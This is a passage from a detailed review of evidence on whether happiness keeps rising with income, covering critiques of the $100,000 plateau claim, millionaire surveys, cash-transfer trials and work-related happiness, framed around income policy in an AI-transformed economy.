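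At the 85th percentile, they unexpectedly found that happiness rises faster with log income above $100,000 than below it (P = 0.023). A ceiling effect could not explain this, because it would flatten the line among the happiest people. But the evidence for acceleration is much weaker than the evidence for flattening. They tested five percentiles, and if no slope really changed at $100,000, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that at least one would show a P value this low.

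The bends for the least happy and the happiest people roughly cancel out, so average happiness rises in a straight line. The gap between the two groups narrows as incomes rise to $100,000 and widens after that. Both original studies missed this because they plotted only averages, which would be enough only if the whole range of happiness moved up together as income rose.

Killingsworth and colleagues note that the unhappy group in the app data is similar in size to the one in the Gallup survey. In the flat part of the 2010 results, 11% of answers reported no positive feelings and 19% reported negative ones. This match is encouraging, though the authors admit it was partly luck. The groups are also not quite the same, because Gallup asked about a single day and so its unhappy group includes cheerful people who had a bad day. People at the bottom of Killingsworth's data felt bad on average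 over many reports.

The slope for unhappy people above $100,000 is uncertain. At the 15th percentile it is 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 1.0. The top of that range is more than half the slope below $100,000, and not far short of the slopes at the 30th and 35th percentiles. Most of the people above $100,000 had less than $200,000, so their incomes span at most one doubling. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, doubts that there is strong evidence for any flattening, because the threshold was assumed rather than estimated.

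### Whether more money would help an unhappy person

Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the misery remaining above $100,000 may come from causes that a high income does not relieve, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. This is a sensible guess, but their analysis did not measure any of these causes.

In an interview with Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, Killingsworth put the point more strongly: "if you're rich and miserable, more money won't help". The 2023 paper does not support such a claim about individuals. Its data are cross-sectional and compare different people at different incomes. The paper says it uses words such as "gain" only for convenience, and it does not adjust for health, age, marriage or anything else that might affect both income and happiness.

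Percentiles would raise a further problem even if higher incomes had caused the differences in happiness. Rohrer and Wenz (2024) point out in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions* that treating the slope at the 15th percentile as the effect of money on unhappy people requires assuming that people would keep roughly the same happiness rank if their incomes changed.

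Suppose that a raise lifts one person's happiness from 40 to 60, because debt was the main cause of their misery. Someone else gets the same raise by taking a stressful job, and their happiness falls from 60 to 40. The lower score is 40 before and after, so the raise seems to do nothing for the least happy, even though the person who started at 40 is now much happier. Rohrer and Wenz think it is implausible to assume that people keep the same happiness rank as their income rises, because money solves some people's problems much better than others'.

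Spending on mental health care might well do more than cash for unhappy people with high incomes. But a flat percentile line cannot show that cash would fail, so a government would need evidence from studies of treatment and of cash to justify choosing care over cash.

The slopes also do not support Capra and Kniesner's view that the happiness associated with an extra dollar does not fall as income rises. For an extra dollar to be associated with as much happiness at $200,000 as at $50,000, the slope against log income would have to be four times as steep at the higher income. At the 30th percentile, the slope is slightly less steep at the higher income, so an extra dollar is associated with about 23% as much happiness at $200,000 as at $50,000. At the 15th percentile, the figure is about 4%. At the 85th percentile, the slope gets steeper as income rises, but the happiness associated with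 an extra dollar would rise only if the slope grew faster than income.

### How much happier people with higher incomes are

All of these differences are small. Killingsworth and colleagues report that median happiness is about 5 points higher, on a 100-point scale, at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. That is a gap of just over four doublings of income, so each doubling is associated with a little more than 1 point. The flattening and the acceleration are smaller still, because they are changes in the strength of an already weak relationship.

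In the 2010 survey, a roughly fourfold difference in income had about the same effect on feelings as a weekend. Caring for an elderly or disabled person had an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction. The effect of the income difference was about twice that of being married and less than a third as large as that of a headache.

These ratios mostly reflect the answers about sadness and worry. For positive feelings, a headache had more than four times the effect of the income difference, and a day without contact with friends or family had seven times the effect. Kahneman and Deaton caution that headaches and solitude may look especially important because the survey asked about them and the feelings for the same day.

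The comparison with a headache can also understate the importance of income, because a headache usually passes while a low income persists. In the answers about sadness and worry, a headache had 3.4 times the effect of a fourfold difference in income. If both effects were causal, a week on the lower income would add about as much sadness and worry as two extra days with a headache.

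## Later tests of the plateau, and the evidence on the very rich

The 2023 reanalysis found a plateau only for the least happy 15% to 20% of people, starting at $100,000. Other researchers have since used the same data to argue either that even this plateau may not exist or that everyone's happiness levels off at about $200,000. They can disagree so widely because the data include few people with high incomes. Surveys of the very rich are small and hard to compare with surveys of everyone else.

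### Whether anything changes at $100,000

Arslan objects that the 2023 analysis fitted separate lines below and above $100,000 without requiring them to meet. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the fitted line jumps upwards at $100,000 and is nearly flat above that. If money simply stops helping unhappy people at that income, there is no reason for their happiness to rise suddenly there. The 2023 paper does not mention the jump.

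A made-up example shows why the jump matters. Suppose the true happiness of unhappy people rises by 1 point with each doubling of income, from 50 at $50,000 to 51 at $100,000 and 52 at $200,000. By chance, the people surveyed just above $100,000 score half a point too high, and those near $200,000 score half a point too low. A separate line for incomes above $100,000 is then flat at 51.5. Money appears to stop mattering above $100,000, but half of the 1-point gain missing from the slope is in the jump from 51 to 51.5 at the dividing line. If the upper line had to start at 51, where the lower one ends, it would slope upwards.

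Arslan tried three other models on the same data:

- Two lines that have to meet at $100,000. The slope does not change significantly at any of the percentiles in the 2023 paper.
- A single straight line. At the 15th percentile it fits well up to $200,000, above which there are few people.
- A spline, which is a flexible curve that can bend wherever the data suggest. It keeps rising past $100,000. If it flattens at all, it does so after $200,000, where it is very uncertain.

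Arslan compared the straight line and the spline by estimating how well each would predict one person's happiness when fitted to everyone else's data. The spline did slightly better at the lower percentiles, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

This is a strong objection to the $100,000 threshold. Choosing the threshold in advance kept Killingsworth and his co-authors from picking the most impressive break, but their test could not show that the line bends there rather than at some higher income. Arslan has not shown that the line is straight, though. Among people above $100,000, happiness at the 15th percentile rises only slightly with income, and it is unclear whether that reflects a real change or the small number of unhappy people with very high incomes.

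Arslan also suggests two ways a real flattening could arise without money becoming less effective at raising happiness. First, extra income might have less predictable effects on people who already have a lot, so that most become happier while a few make themselves miserable. The least happy would then show no gain, even though a raise would still probably make any given person happier. Second, the data record income before tax, and take-home pay rises more slowly. If someone pays 20% of their income in tax at $100,000 and 28% at $200,000, doubling their pay raises what they keep by 80%. That would make the slope look about 15% too low, far less than the fall from 1.90 to 0.34 that the 2023 paper reports at the 15th percentile.

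### A possible plateau at $200,000

In *Evidence for well-being plateauing around $200,000 per year*, the economist Bennedsen (2024) also fits two separate lines and allows a jump between them, but chooses where to divide them by trying each possible threshold and keeping the one with the smallest squared errors. The best threshold for average happiness is between $175,000 and $250,000, and the line above it is flat. With the threshold at $200,000, the lines above it are also flat at all five happiness percentiles examined, from the 15th to the 85th. On this analysis, nearly everyone's happiness levels off, at about twice the income in the 2023 paper.

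The $200,000 figure is no more exact than the $75,000 figure was in 2010. The data have 15 income brackets, and everyone in a bracket is assigned the same income. No bracket has a value between $175,000 and $250,000, so any threshold in that gap fits equally well.

Only three brackets lie above the gap, with values of $250,000, $400,000 and $625,000. They contain slightly more than 9% of the sample, or about 3,000 people, with roughly 400 in the top bracket. Killingsworth's 2021 slope implies that people with $625,000 should be about a tenth of a standard deviation happier than people with $250,000. The margin of error on the average for 400 people is about as large, so the data could easily fail to show a rise even if happiness kept increasing at the same rate.

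Careless answers could also flatten the line at the top, even if they were too rare to affect the middle of the income range. If 100 of the 33,391 participants picked the top bracket by mistake, they would make up 0.3% of the sample but a quarter of that bracket. If they were about as happy as typical earners, their answers would hide about half of the expected rise between $250,000 and $625,000. Nobody has shown that this happened.

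Finding the best-fitting threshold does not show that the line really breaks there, because some threshold always fits best, even in data scattered around a perfectly straight line. Showing a break takes a separate test, which Bennedsen does not report. The analysis also assumes exactly one break, with a straight line on either side, and leaves out everything apart from income that affects happiness. Bennedsen acknowledges these assumptions and concludes that the question needs more research.

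Arslan and Bennedsen agree that $100,000 is probably not special, and both find hints that happiness flattens above $200,000. Both use data from the same 33,391 people, so Bennedsen's result does not independently confirm Arslan's. In Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* (2023), however, Killingsworth describes the data as "pretty good" up to about $500,000 and strongly suspects that happiness keeps rising for a while beyond that. The data show that people with incomes above $200,000 are happier on average than people with middle incomes, but are much less informative about whether happiness still rises between $250,000 and $500,000.

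### Tests on other data

An informal replication of the 2023 analysis used the 2012 Health Survey for England, in which 7,179 adults answered 14 questions about their feelings and how well they were coping with life. It split the sample at an income of £50,000, above which wellbeing kept rising at the 50th, 70th and 85th percentiles, but there was no clear rise at any percentile it tested from the 5th to the 35th. The group with no clear rise was therefore about twice as large as in the American data.

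This gives some support to the 2023 pattern, since the country, questions and collection method all differed. But only 1,332 people had incomes above £50,000, and few of them can have been unhappy. Two of the slopes were exactly zero, perhaps because the scores are whole numbers, so a percentile doesn't change until enough people score a full point higher. The replication assumed its threshold, so Arslan's objection applies to it too.

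Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, analysed surveys of more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States without assuming a threshold or a particular curve. They used algorithms that combine many decision trees. Each tree splits people into groups, for example by whether their income is above a certain amount, and predicts the average life satisfaction of each group. Together, the trees can produce a curve of almost any shape. The researchers then examined how predicted life satisfaction changed with income when health, age, employment and other factors were held constant.

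The predictions followed the logarithmic curve over much of the income range but stopped rising at about €50,000 in Germany and £40,000 in Britain. Oparina and colleagues found no plateau in the American data, but they could hardly have detected one at a high income, because the top bracket includes everyone with $100,000 or more.

The European thresholds are adjusted for household size, so larger households need a higher income to reach them. On the scale the researchers used, a couple with two young children needs 2.1 times the income of a single adult to be equally well off. For that family, the thresholds are about €105,000 and €84,000.

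The plateaus are still surprising, because they are in life satisfaction, and Kahneman and Deaton found a plateau only in feelings. The method may partly explain them. A decision tree gives everyone above its highest income split the same prediction, and it is unlikely to add another split where there are few people and the gains are small. The curve therefore tends to go flat at the highest incomes whether or not wellbeing does. The analysis also holds home ownership and health constant, so the curve leaves out any effect money has on life satisfaction by paying for a house or better health.

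The largest claims about satiation come from Jebb, Tay, Diener and Oishi's *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world* (2018), which fitted splines to data from many countries. *Behavioral economics*, a study of investors' happiness, reports that the 2018 paper put the global satiation point at $95,000 for life evaluation and found that satiation began at about $60,000 for emotional wellbeing. The satiation points varied widely between regions and were generally higher in richer ones.

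That variation matters more for policy than the global figures do. If $95,000 were enough for anyone, a government could use it as a permanent target. But if the satiation point is higher where other people are richer, it may rise as a society's income does, and an income floor set at today's level would then become too low.

Some studies find that daily happiness does not rise with income at all. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* (2022) reviews this research and cites work that found no relationship in the American Time Use Survey, and a similar result from Germany. The relationship between income and momentary feelings is weak, so whether a study detects it can depend on which questions the study asks or how it treats income.

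The tests also define a plateau in different ways:

| Test | Measure | Evidence that counts as a plateau | Where it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killingsworth and colleagues (2023) | Feelings at random moments | Little or no slope above an assumed threshold | $100,000, for the least happy 15% to 20% |
| Arslan | The same data | A bent curve predicts clearly better than a straight line | No clear plateau |
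| Bennedsen | The same data | No slope above the best-fitting threshold | About $200,000, at every percentile tested |
| English replication | Feelings and coping | No clear slope above an assumed threshold | £50,000, up to the 35th percentile |
| Oparina and colleagues | Life satisfaction | Predictions stop rising | €50,000 and £40,000, adjusted for household size |
| Jebb and colleagues | Life evaluation and feelings | A flexible curve stops rising | $95,000 for life evaluation, lower for feelings |

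In several of these tests, the absence of a clear rise counts as a plateau, although it may only reflect a shortage of data. A stricter test would be whether the data can rule out a rise as steep as the one at lower incomes. The 2023 result for the 15th percentile passes this test because its margin of error above $100,000 excludes the slope found below that income, but it passes only if the analysis includes the jump that Arslan criticises.

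### Millionaires and the Forbes 400

To address the shortage of rich participants, Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness: Extended Evidence Against Satiation* (2024) draws on earlier studies of millionaires from several countries and members of the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans. It compares their life satisfaction with that of more than 33,000 employed Americans. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, reports that people with low incomes averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale, while the wealthy groups averaged close to 6. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people with middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people with middle and low incomes.

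If those differences reflect money, wellbeing keeps rising far beyond a middle income. According to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), the wealthy groups were also significantly happier than people earning more than $500,000 a year, which contradicts a plateau at $200,000.

The comparison depends on two unusual samples. The Forbes group consists of 49 people from the 1983 list, each worth more than $125 million at the time, or roughly $400 million in 2024 prices. Most were probably not billionaires, although news reports called them that. The millionaires come from a survey that a market research firm conducted in 17 countries in 2012 for a large financial institution. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018) analysed it in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*. Only 24% of the 2,129 participants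 lived in the United States, and the median participant was between 45 and 54 years old, compared with 33 in Killingsworth's American sample.

The millionaires' incomes make the comparison harder to believe. If "low income" means about $15,000, an income of $75,000 is five times as high. On a logarithmic curve, a further gain in wellbeing three times as large would take three more fivefold increases, to about $9.4 million a year. Some people on the Forbes list may have had incomes that high, but the millionaires' median personal income was between $100,000 and $150,000, and more than a third reported less than $50,000.

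Wealth can improve someone's life without adding to their income, by providing security and letting them retire. But many Americans who earn over $500,000 must also be millionaires, so a large gap in satisfaction between them and the millionaires in the other survey is suspicious. The gap could easily come from differences in the participants' ages and countries, the wording of the questions, or the kind of wealthy person who agrees to answer a bank's survey.

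The two wealthy groups also score about the same, although the typical fortune in the Forbes group was more than 15 times that of the millionaires, even before adjusting for inflation. If satisfaction kept rising with wealth, the Forbes group should have scored noticeably higher. But it had only 49 people, which gives a margin of error of about 0.3 of a point, so this comparison is also weak evidence.

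### Comparing millionaires with one another

Comparing richer and poorer millionaires within the same survey avoids most of these problems, because everyone answered the same question and was recruited by the same firm. Donnelly and colleagues made this comparison in the 2012 survey and in a 2013 survey with 2,026 participants worth at least $1 million. The table shows average life satisfaction in 2012, on a scale from 1 to 7, and average happiness with life in 2013, on a scale from 1 to 10.

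| Net worth in 2012 survey | Satisfaction (1–7) | Net worth in 2013 survey | Happiness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5–2.9 million | 5.79 | $1–1.9 million | 7.81 |
| $3–7.9 million | 5.81 | $2–4.9 million | 7.87 |
| $8–14.9 million | 5.97 | $5–9.9 million | 7.72 |
| $15 million or more | 5.84 | $10 million or more | 8.03 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that more wealth goes with more happiness only above about $8 million in one survey and $10 million in the other. The results are too erratic to support a turning point. In 2012 the richest group scored lower than the group below it, and its advantage over the least wealthy group was not statistically significant. More strikingly, all of these differences are small.

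The gaps between the top and bottom wealth groups are smaller than a logarithmic curve would predict. The lowest of the six slopes that Layard and colleagues found for income would imply a gap of at least 0.34 of a point in 2012. The actual gap was 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.16. In 2013 the predicted gap was at least 0.52 and the actual one was 0.22, with a margin of about 0.23. This calculation assumes that a given percentage difference in wealth matters as much as the same percentage difference in income, which may be wrong. Many of the millionaires were also near the top of the scale, with little room to give a higher answer. Still, the comparison within each survey deserves more weight than the large gap between separate surveys, and it suggests that satisfaction rises slowly, if at all, among people who already have a million dollars.

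The millionaires' satisfaction varied far more with where they lived than with how much they had. In 2012, net worth alone explained less than 1% of the variation, while adding country of residence explained a further 12%. Some of the difference between countries may reflect national habits in answering surveys, which is another reason not to compare a 17-country sample with an American one.

The participants expected more from money than the comparison supports. Those in the 2013 survey who had not rated their happiness at the maximum also said how much more wealth would make them one point happier. About 37% said no increase would, 22% said they would need to double their wealth, and 18% said 50% more would be enough. People with more than $10 million gave much the same answers as people with $1 million, although the richest group had at least five times the wealth of the least wealthy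 group and was only 0.2 of a point happier.

Donnelly and colleagues also compared earned and unearned wealth. Participants ticked the main sources of their fortunes, and the researchers counted inheritance and marriage as unearned. After adjusting for net worth, age, country and other factors, people with only earned sources averaged 5.88 out of 7 in 2012, compared with 5.66 for those with only unearned sources. In 2013 the averages were 7.89 and 7.66 out of 10.

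This is only a weak reason for caution about sharing AI-generated wealth through transfers, even though the recipients would not have earned the money. The differences are small, and the researchers had no information on how much each source contributed, so someone who inherited $10 million and saved $50,000 counted as having earned half their wealth. People who build fortunes may also have been happier or more driven to begin with. And an heir among people who work for a living is in a different position from a citizen who receives the same payment as everyone else.

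### Incomes beyond the data

Killingsworth told CBS News that it was "hard to say" whether happiness eventually plateaus at some level of wealth, and added that few people are rich enough for it to matter. The second point is reasonable for the United States today, but it would not be if AI made very high incomes common.

In the AGI scenario that Korinek describes, the economy grows by 18% a year, which would make it 100 times as large after 28 years. If every household's income grew at the same rate, a household with $75,000 a year would end up with $7.5 million a year. The American experience-sampling data treat everyone above $500,000 as a single group, so they can't show whether wellbeing differs between $1 million and $7.5 million.

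Curves that are almost the same within the range of the data can differ widely at incomes far above it. Suppose that at $75,000, wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10 rises at a rate of 0.6 of a point per unit of log income, which is near the middle of Layard and colleagues' estimates. Going from $75,000 to $200,000 then adds 0.59 of a point on a logarithmic curve, 0.52 on a curve with a ceiling (*η* = 1.26), and 0.59 on a curve that is logarithmic up to a threshold of $200,000 and flat after that. Most surveys couldn't detect a difference of 0.07 of a point. But going from $75,000 to $7.5 million adds 2.8 points on the logarithmic curve, 1.6 on the curve with a ceiling, and still only 0.59 on the curve with a threshold.

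The logarithmic rise in today's surveys also cannot continue indefinitely, because the scale stops at 10. On this curve, someone who rates their life at 7 would reach 9.8 if their income rose 100-fold, and another tenfold increase would take them to 11.1. Their answers would have to level off at 10 even if their life kept improving at the same rate. They might also start to use the scale differently, giving a 7 to a life they would once have rated a 10. A plateau in future surveys might therefore reflect the limits of the scale.

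Another difficulty is that surveys measure what money does for people given what they can buy now. In 1900, no fortune could buy antibiotics, so a survey of rich people might have found that wealth did little for parents whose children had fallen ill. That would have been true only until effective drugs existed. If wellbeing does level off at $200,000 today, the reason may be that people with that much already have most of the things on sale that make a lasting difference. Advanced AI could add to those things, for example by finding treatments for depression, chronic pain or the diseases of old age. It could also make such treatments cheap enough that people would not need a high income to get them.

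Longer healthy life would be especially easy to miss, because wellbeing surveys measure how good life is at a given time, not how long it lasts. If a new treatment let someone live 100 years instead of 80, and they rated their life 8 out of 10 every year either way, a chart of wellbeing against income would look flat. Yet if wellbeing adds up over time and 0 on the scale means a life that is neither good nor bad, the extra 20 years would be worth as much as raising all of the original 80 years from 8 to 10.

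## Whether money itself raises wellbeing, with and without work

Most of the surveys behind the income curve compare different people, so temperament or health, rather than money, may explain some of the gap in wellbeing between richer and poorer people. As an extreme case, suppose half of a population is naturally cheerful, rates life at 8 and earns $80,000, while the other half rates life at 6 and earns $40,000. A survey would show that people with twice the income rate their lives 2 points higher, even if money had no effect on anyone's wellbeing.

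The curve can also be flatter than the true effect of money on wellbeing. People misremember their incomes, and a single year's income may be unusual, so the measured relationship is weaker than the real one. Well-paid jobs also often involve long hours and stress, so the same money might do more for someone who received it without the job.

The best remedy is to choose who gets the money at random. With enough participants, recipients and non-recipients will have similar health, temperament and prospects, so any later difference between the groups must come from the money or how they received it. Researchers usually report this difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. A gain of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

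### Cash transfers in poorer countries

The largest body of evidence comes from programmes that give money to poor households in Africa, Asia and Latin America. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022) combined 45 studies covering 116,999 people. After an average of two years, the money had raised recipients' subjective wellbeing by 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.18) and improved their mental health by 0.07 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.09).

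Some of those studies did not assign the money at random. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) included only randomised evaluations, covering 72 programmes that gave cash without conditions, and also found a clear average gain in psychological wellbeing. However, *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing* cites a programme in Ecuador that gave families monthly payments worth 10% of their income and either had no effect on the poorest mothers' mental health or worsened it.

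Larger cash transfers raise wellbeing more. Orkin and Ridley's review, *Psychology and Cash Transfers*, reports that doubling a household's income raises wellbeing or mental health by about 0.2 SD in the first year, and that the gain shrinks by about 0.02 SD a year. At that rate the gain would disappear after about ten years, although few studies have followed people for more than five.

The gain is close to what the income curve predicts. At a slope of 0.6, near the middle of Layard and colleagues' estimates, doubling someone's income adds 0.42 of a point on a scale from 0 to 10, which is also about 0.2 SD if the standard deviation is 2 points. But the match may be partly luck, because in the regressions recipients seem to feel somewhat better however little they get, perhaps because they feel fortunate or believe that someone chose them for a reason. In McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen's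 *Cash transfers* (2020), a working version of the same review, each doubling of income added only 0.10 SD. So among poor people, between half and all of the curve's slope could be an effect of money.

Orkin and Ridley find little sign that recipients exaggerate their happiness out of gratitude or to keep the payments coming. In one experiment, researchers told some people that they expected them to report less depression and told others the opposite, and this did not change their answers. Suicide figures do not depend on what people tell interviewers, and a cash programme in Indonesia reduced suicides by 18%. However, two trials found no change in cortisol, a stress hormone, even though recipients said they felt better. Orkin and Ridley consider cortisol a poor substitute for asking people.

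A few trials have compared cash with psychological treatment, the alternative that the 2023 American reanalysis seemed to support for unhappy people with high incomes. In a Kenyan trial, cash reduced symptoms of depression or anxiety by 0.16 SD, while a more expensive course of therapy had no effect after a year, even among participants who were depressed. That result is unusual, since therapy typically reduces depression a good deal. In a Liberian trial among young men involved in crime, neither cash nor therapy alone reduced depression. Both trials involved poor people, so they don't show what would help a miserable person with an income of $200,000 a year.

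### Whether the gains shrink as income rises

If the curve describes an effect of money, the same sum should raise a poor person's wellbeing much more than a rich person's. Dwyer and Dunn (2022), in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, tested this with $2 million from two anonymous donors. They gave $10,000 each to 200 people in three lower-income countries (Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya) and four higher-income ones (Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States), and compared them with a control group of 100.

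Recipients became happier than the control group, and those in lower-income countries gained three times as much as those in higher-income countries. People with $10,000 a year gained twice as much as people with $100,000. In a commentary on the experiment, *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) note that the gains lasted at least six months, but warn that the result depends on how people turn feelings into numbers.

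Poorer recipients gained more than richer ones, as the curve predicts, but the difference was smaller than predicted. The gift doubles a year's income for someone with $10,000 and adds 10% for someone with $100,000. On the logarithmic curve, the poorer person should gain about seven times as much, and with a curvature of 1.26 about twelve times as much. If people spread the gift over many years, the logarithmic prediction is closer to ten times. The observed ratio of two fits a curvature of only about 0.35, which would make the case for moving money from rich to poor considerably weaker than the surveys do.

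This evidence is too weak to justify replacing 1.26 with 0.35. The lower estimate comes from 200 recipients, all English-speaking Twitter users and mostly well educated and fairly liberal. A surprise gift from a stranger may also delight people whatever their income. If that extra lift were the same for everyone, it would pull the ratio of poor recipients' gains to rich recipients' gains towards one, and the curvature of the remaining effect would be higher than 0.35. A permanent income from the government would lose that surprise.

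Dwyer and Dunn could detect a benefit for people with household incomes up to $123,000, where the margin of error begins to include zero. A larger experiment would probably have detected gains at higher incomes, unless the effect really does vanish there. So $123,000 isn't necessarily the income at which money stops helping, although Basic Income Today's *Small study suggests money can buy happiness* presents it that way in its headline.

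What people bought with the money also mattered. The researchers later examined 3,225 purchases, and UBC News' *Money buys happiness in different ways depending on where you live* (2025) reports that gifts and time-saving services, such as house cleaning, brought more happiness in the richer countries than in the poorer ones. Paying off debt or paying for housing brought less. Recipients chose their own purchases, so the comparison does not prove that a government could raise happiness by steering what people buy. But it suggests that money might keep helping people who already have the basics because they can spend it on services that save them time.

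Lotteries offer another test, since chance decides which ticket-holders win. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) studied Swedish lotteries, and Romero et al. (2021) pooled studies of lottery wins with trials of transfers. According to Orkin and Ridley, this work indicates that cash programmes in poorer countries raise wellbeing by more, in standard deviations, than lottery wins do in richer ones. This again fits the idea that an extra dollar adds less wellbeing as income rises, though Swedish ticket-holders and Kenyan farmers differ in many ways besides income.

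### Weak and fading effects in the United States

Trials among poor Americans have been much less encouraging. In the most ambitious, the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study* traces the project to OpenAI head Sam Altman's belief that some form of basic income may become necessary as AI replaces workers.

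Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and their co-authors found that recipients reported higher wellbeing than the control group in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. In the companion paper on health, *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Miller, Rhodes and colleagues found large improvements in stress and in having enough to eat, but these also soon faded. Mental health did not improve after the first year, and by the second year the researchers could rule out even very small gains.

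How surprising this is depends on how large a gain the curve predicts. The critique *Would a universal basic income (UBI) work?* puts participants' average household income before the trial at $29,900, so the payments left recipients with about 37% more than the control group. The slope used earlier predicts that this would raise life satisfaction by about 0.19 points, or roughly 0.1 SD. Killingsworth's much shallower slope predicts a rise of only 0.035 SD in moment-to-moment happiness. A trial of 3,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.08 SD before any statistical refinements, so it could easily miss the predicted gain in momentary happiness but had a fair chance of detecting the one in life satisfaction.

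The health results give more reason to doubt cross-sectional curves. Richer Americans are healthier, yet the money did not improve recipients' physical health, and the gain implied by the usual correlation was well outside the margin of error. Presumably much of that correlation exists because healthy people earn more, or because something else affects both health and income. Poor health also makes people unhappy, so some of the correlation between income and wellbeing probably has the same causes.

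Getting used to the money cannot fully explain why the gains in wellbeing faded, because most people in surveys have also had time to get used to their incomes, and those with higher incomes still report higher wellbeing. A better objection is that three years of payments are not a permanent income. According to the critique of the trial, $1,000 a month for life would make someone radically richer and safer, whereas a recipient who knows the money will stop cannot safely build a life around it. Still, the gains disappeared while recipients had many payments left.

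People can also want money for reasons that wellbeing scores do not measure. Eva, one of the researchers, points out in the forum post *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard* that nobody was seen turning down the transfers, and that the money gave recipients more choice even when it did not make them feel better. The results are less disappointing if a good life consists of getting what one wants than if only feelings matter.

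Smaller, one-off payments did no better. Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues (2024, *How Effective Is (More) Money?*) gave $2,000 to 699 poor Americans, $500 to 1,374 and nothing to 3,170 between July 2020 and May 2021. For the typical participant, $2,000 was two months' household income. Surveys after one, six and fifteen weeks showed no benefit from either amount. Both groups of recipients reported worse finances, health and psychological wellbeing than the people who received nothing, even though bank records suggest that recipients spent the money mainly on bills and other necessities.

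Social scientists, policymakers and the general public had instead expected improvements, with average predictions ranging from 0.16 to 0.65 SD depending on the payment, the outcome and the date. The income curve implies a much smaller gain of about 0.05 SD in life satisfaction from adding $2,000 to one year's income. But no version of the curve predicts that money makes people feel worse.

Some of the apparent harm may come from differences in who answered the surveys. Only 80% of the control group answered any of the later surveys, compared with 90% and 88% of the two groups that received cash. If the control participants who dropped out were doing worst, the results would make the control group look better off than it was. Jaroszewicz and colleagues accept that this could exaggerate the negative effect, but calculate that it is very unlikely to hide a meaningful benefit.

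Their preferred explanation is that the money made people look harder at their finances. Recipients thought more about money, listed more needs they couldn't meet and felt more overwhelmed by the needs of people outside their household. A person who owes $6,000 may try not to think about it until they get a cheque for $2,000 and have to decide which bills to leave unpaid. The negative answers came mainly when people judged how things were going, and less when they reported amounts or counted days. If this explanation is right, a larger sum could have the opposite effect because it would clear the debts. There was no sign of this in the results, which didn't differ between $500 and $2,000, but $2,000 may have been far too little.

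The most recent American result does not strengthen the case for modest payments. *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health* (Duncan, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,000 mothers with household incomes below the poverty line and their babies. Payments of $333 a month for the first four years of the child's life did not improve the mothers' mental health.

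These results are hard to reconcile with the $10,000 gifts, which helped people in rich countries too. The length of the studies explains some of the conflict. Kaiser and Oswald describe gains over six months, and the OpenResearch recipients were also happier in their first year. The gift experiment cannot show what would have happened in a second year. The amount probably matters as well, since $10,000 at once can pay off a debt that $333 a month would barely reduce. So far, there is good evidence that cash produces lasting gains for poor people in poor countries, but only weak evidence that it does for poor people in the United States.

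### Higher pay and happiness at work

Nearly all of these payments came on top of whatever people earned. If AI takes over most paid work, transfers would have to replace earnings, so it matters how much of the benefit of a high income comes from the money and how much from the job.

In *Higher Earners Are Happier, But Not At Work* (2025), Killingsworth analyzed more than 1.8 million experience-sampling reports from nearly 30,000 employed American adults, who also recorded what they were doing at the time. Knowledge at Wharton reports that happiness outside work rose steadily with personal income. During work, for most people, it stayed flat or fell slightly as income rose.

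Killingsworth suggests two reasons. First, money is hard to use at work. You can pay someone to mow the lawn, but you "can't pay your boss to be nicer to you". Second, longer hours and more stress may cancel out the advantages of well-paid jobs, such as more autonomy and prestige. The exception was people earning between $200,000 and $600,000, about the top 3% of the sample, who were the happiest at work. Killingsworth thinks they have unusual control over what they do. Even they were happier when not working.

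This means the overall curve may understate how much money raises wellbeing outside work. If work takes up a third of someone's waking hours and extra income doesn't raise their wellbeing during that time, the slope for the other two-thirds must be 1.5 times the average. High earners also tend to work longer, which leaves them fewer hours to enjoy the money. On this evidence, the same income could make people happier if it came without the job.

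Money earned by someone else in the household comes closest to an income that doesn't depend on one's own work. People with more of it were happier both at work and outside it. Among people with the same total household income, those who earned a smaller share of it themselves were happier at work. A partner's salary pays for the same comforts as one's own without the extra responsibility at work.

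A partner's salary could also let someone take a pleasant job with low pay. If that explains the pattern, a guaranteed income might improve working life by letting people turn down bad jobs. But in the OpenResearch trial, Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions and could rule out even small improvements in the quality of recipients' jobs, although $1,000 a month for three years is a much weaker guarantee than a well-paid partner's salary.

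The larger limitation is that everyone in Killingsworth's study had a job. They may enjoy their evenings and weekends partly because they are resting from work and their friends and family are also free. Stevenson makes a similar point about the growth of leisure in the 20th century, when wellbeing depended on shared weekends and school holidays as well as on the number of free hours. A person whose whole week is free might not enjoy a Wednesday afternoon as much as employed people enjoy a Saturday.

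### Losing a job, and getting one

Evidence on job loss suggests that work is more than a burden people accept for pay. Orkin and Ridley compare cash transfers in poorer countries with life events in richer ones. A typical transfer raises life satisfaction about as much as it rises around the year people marry, but the gain is substantially smaller than the immediate fall after losing a job. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, adds that job loss significantly increases mortality, which would be strange if work were only a burden.

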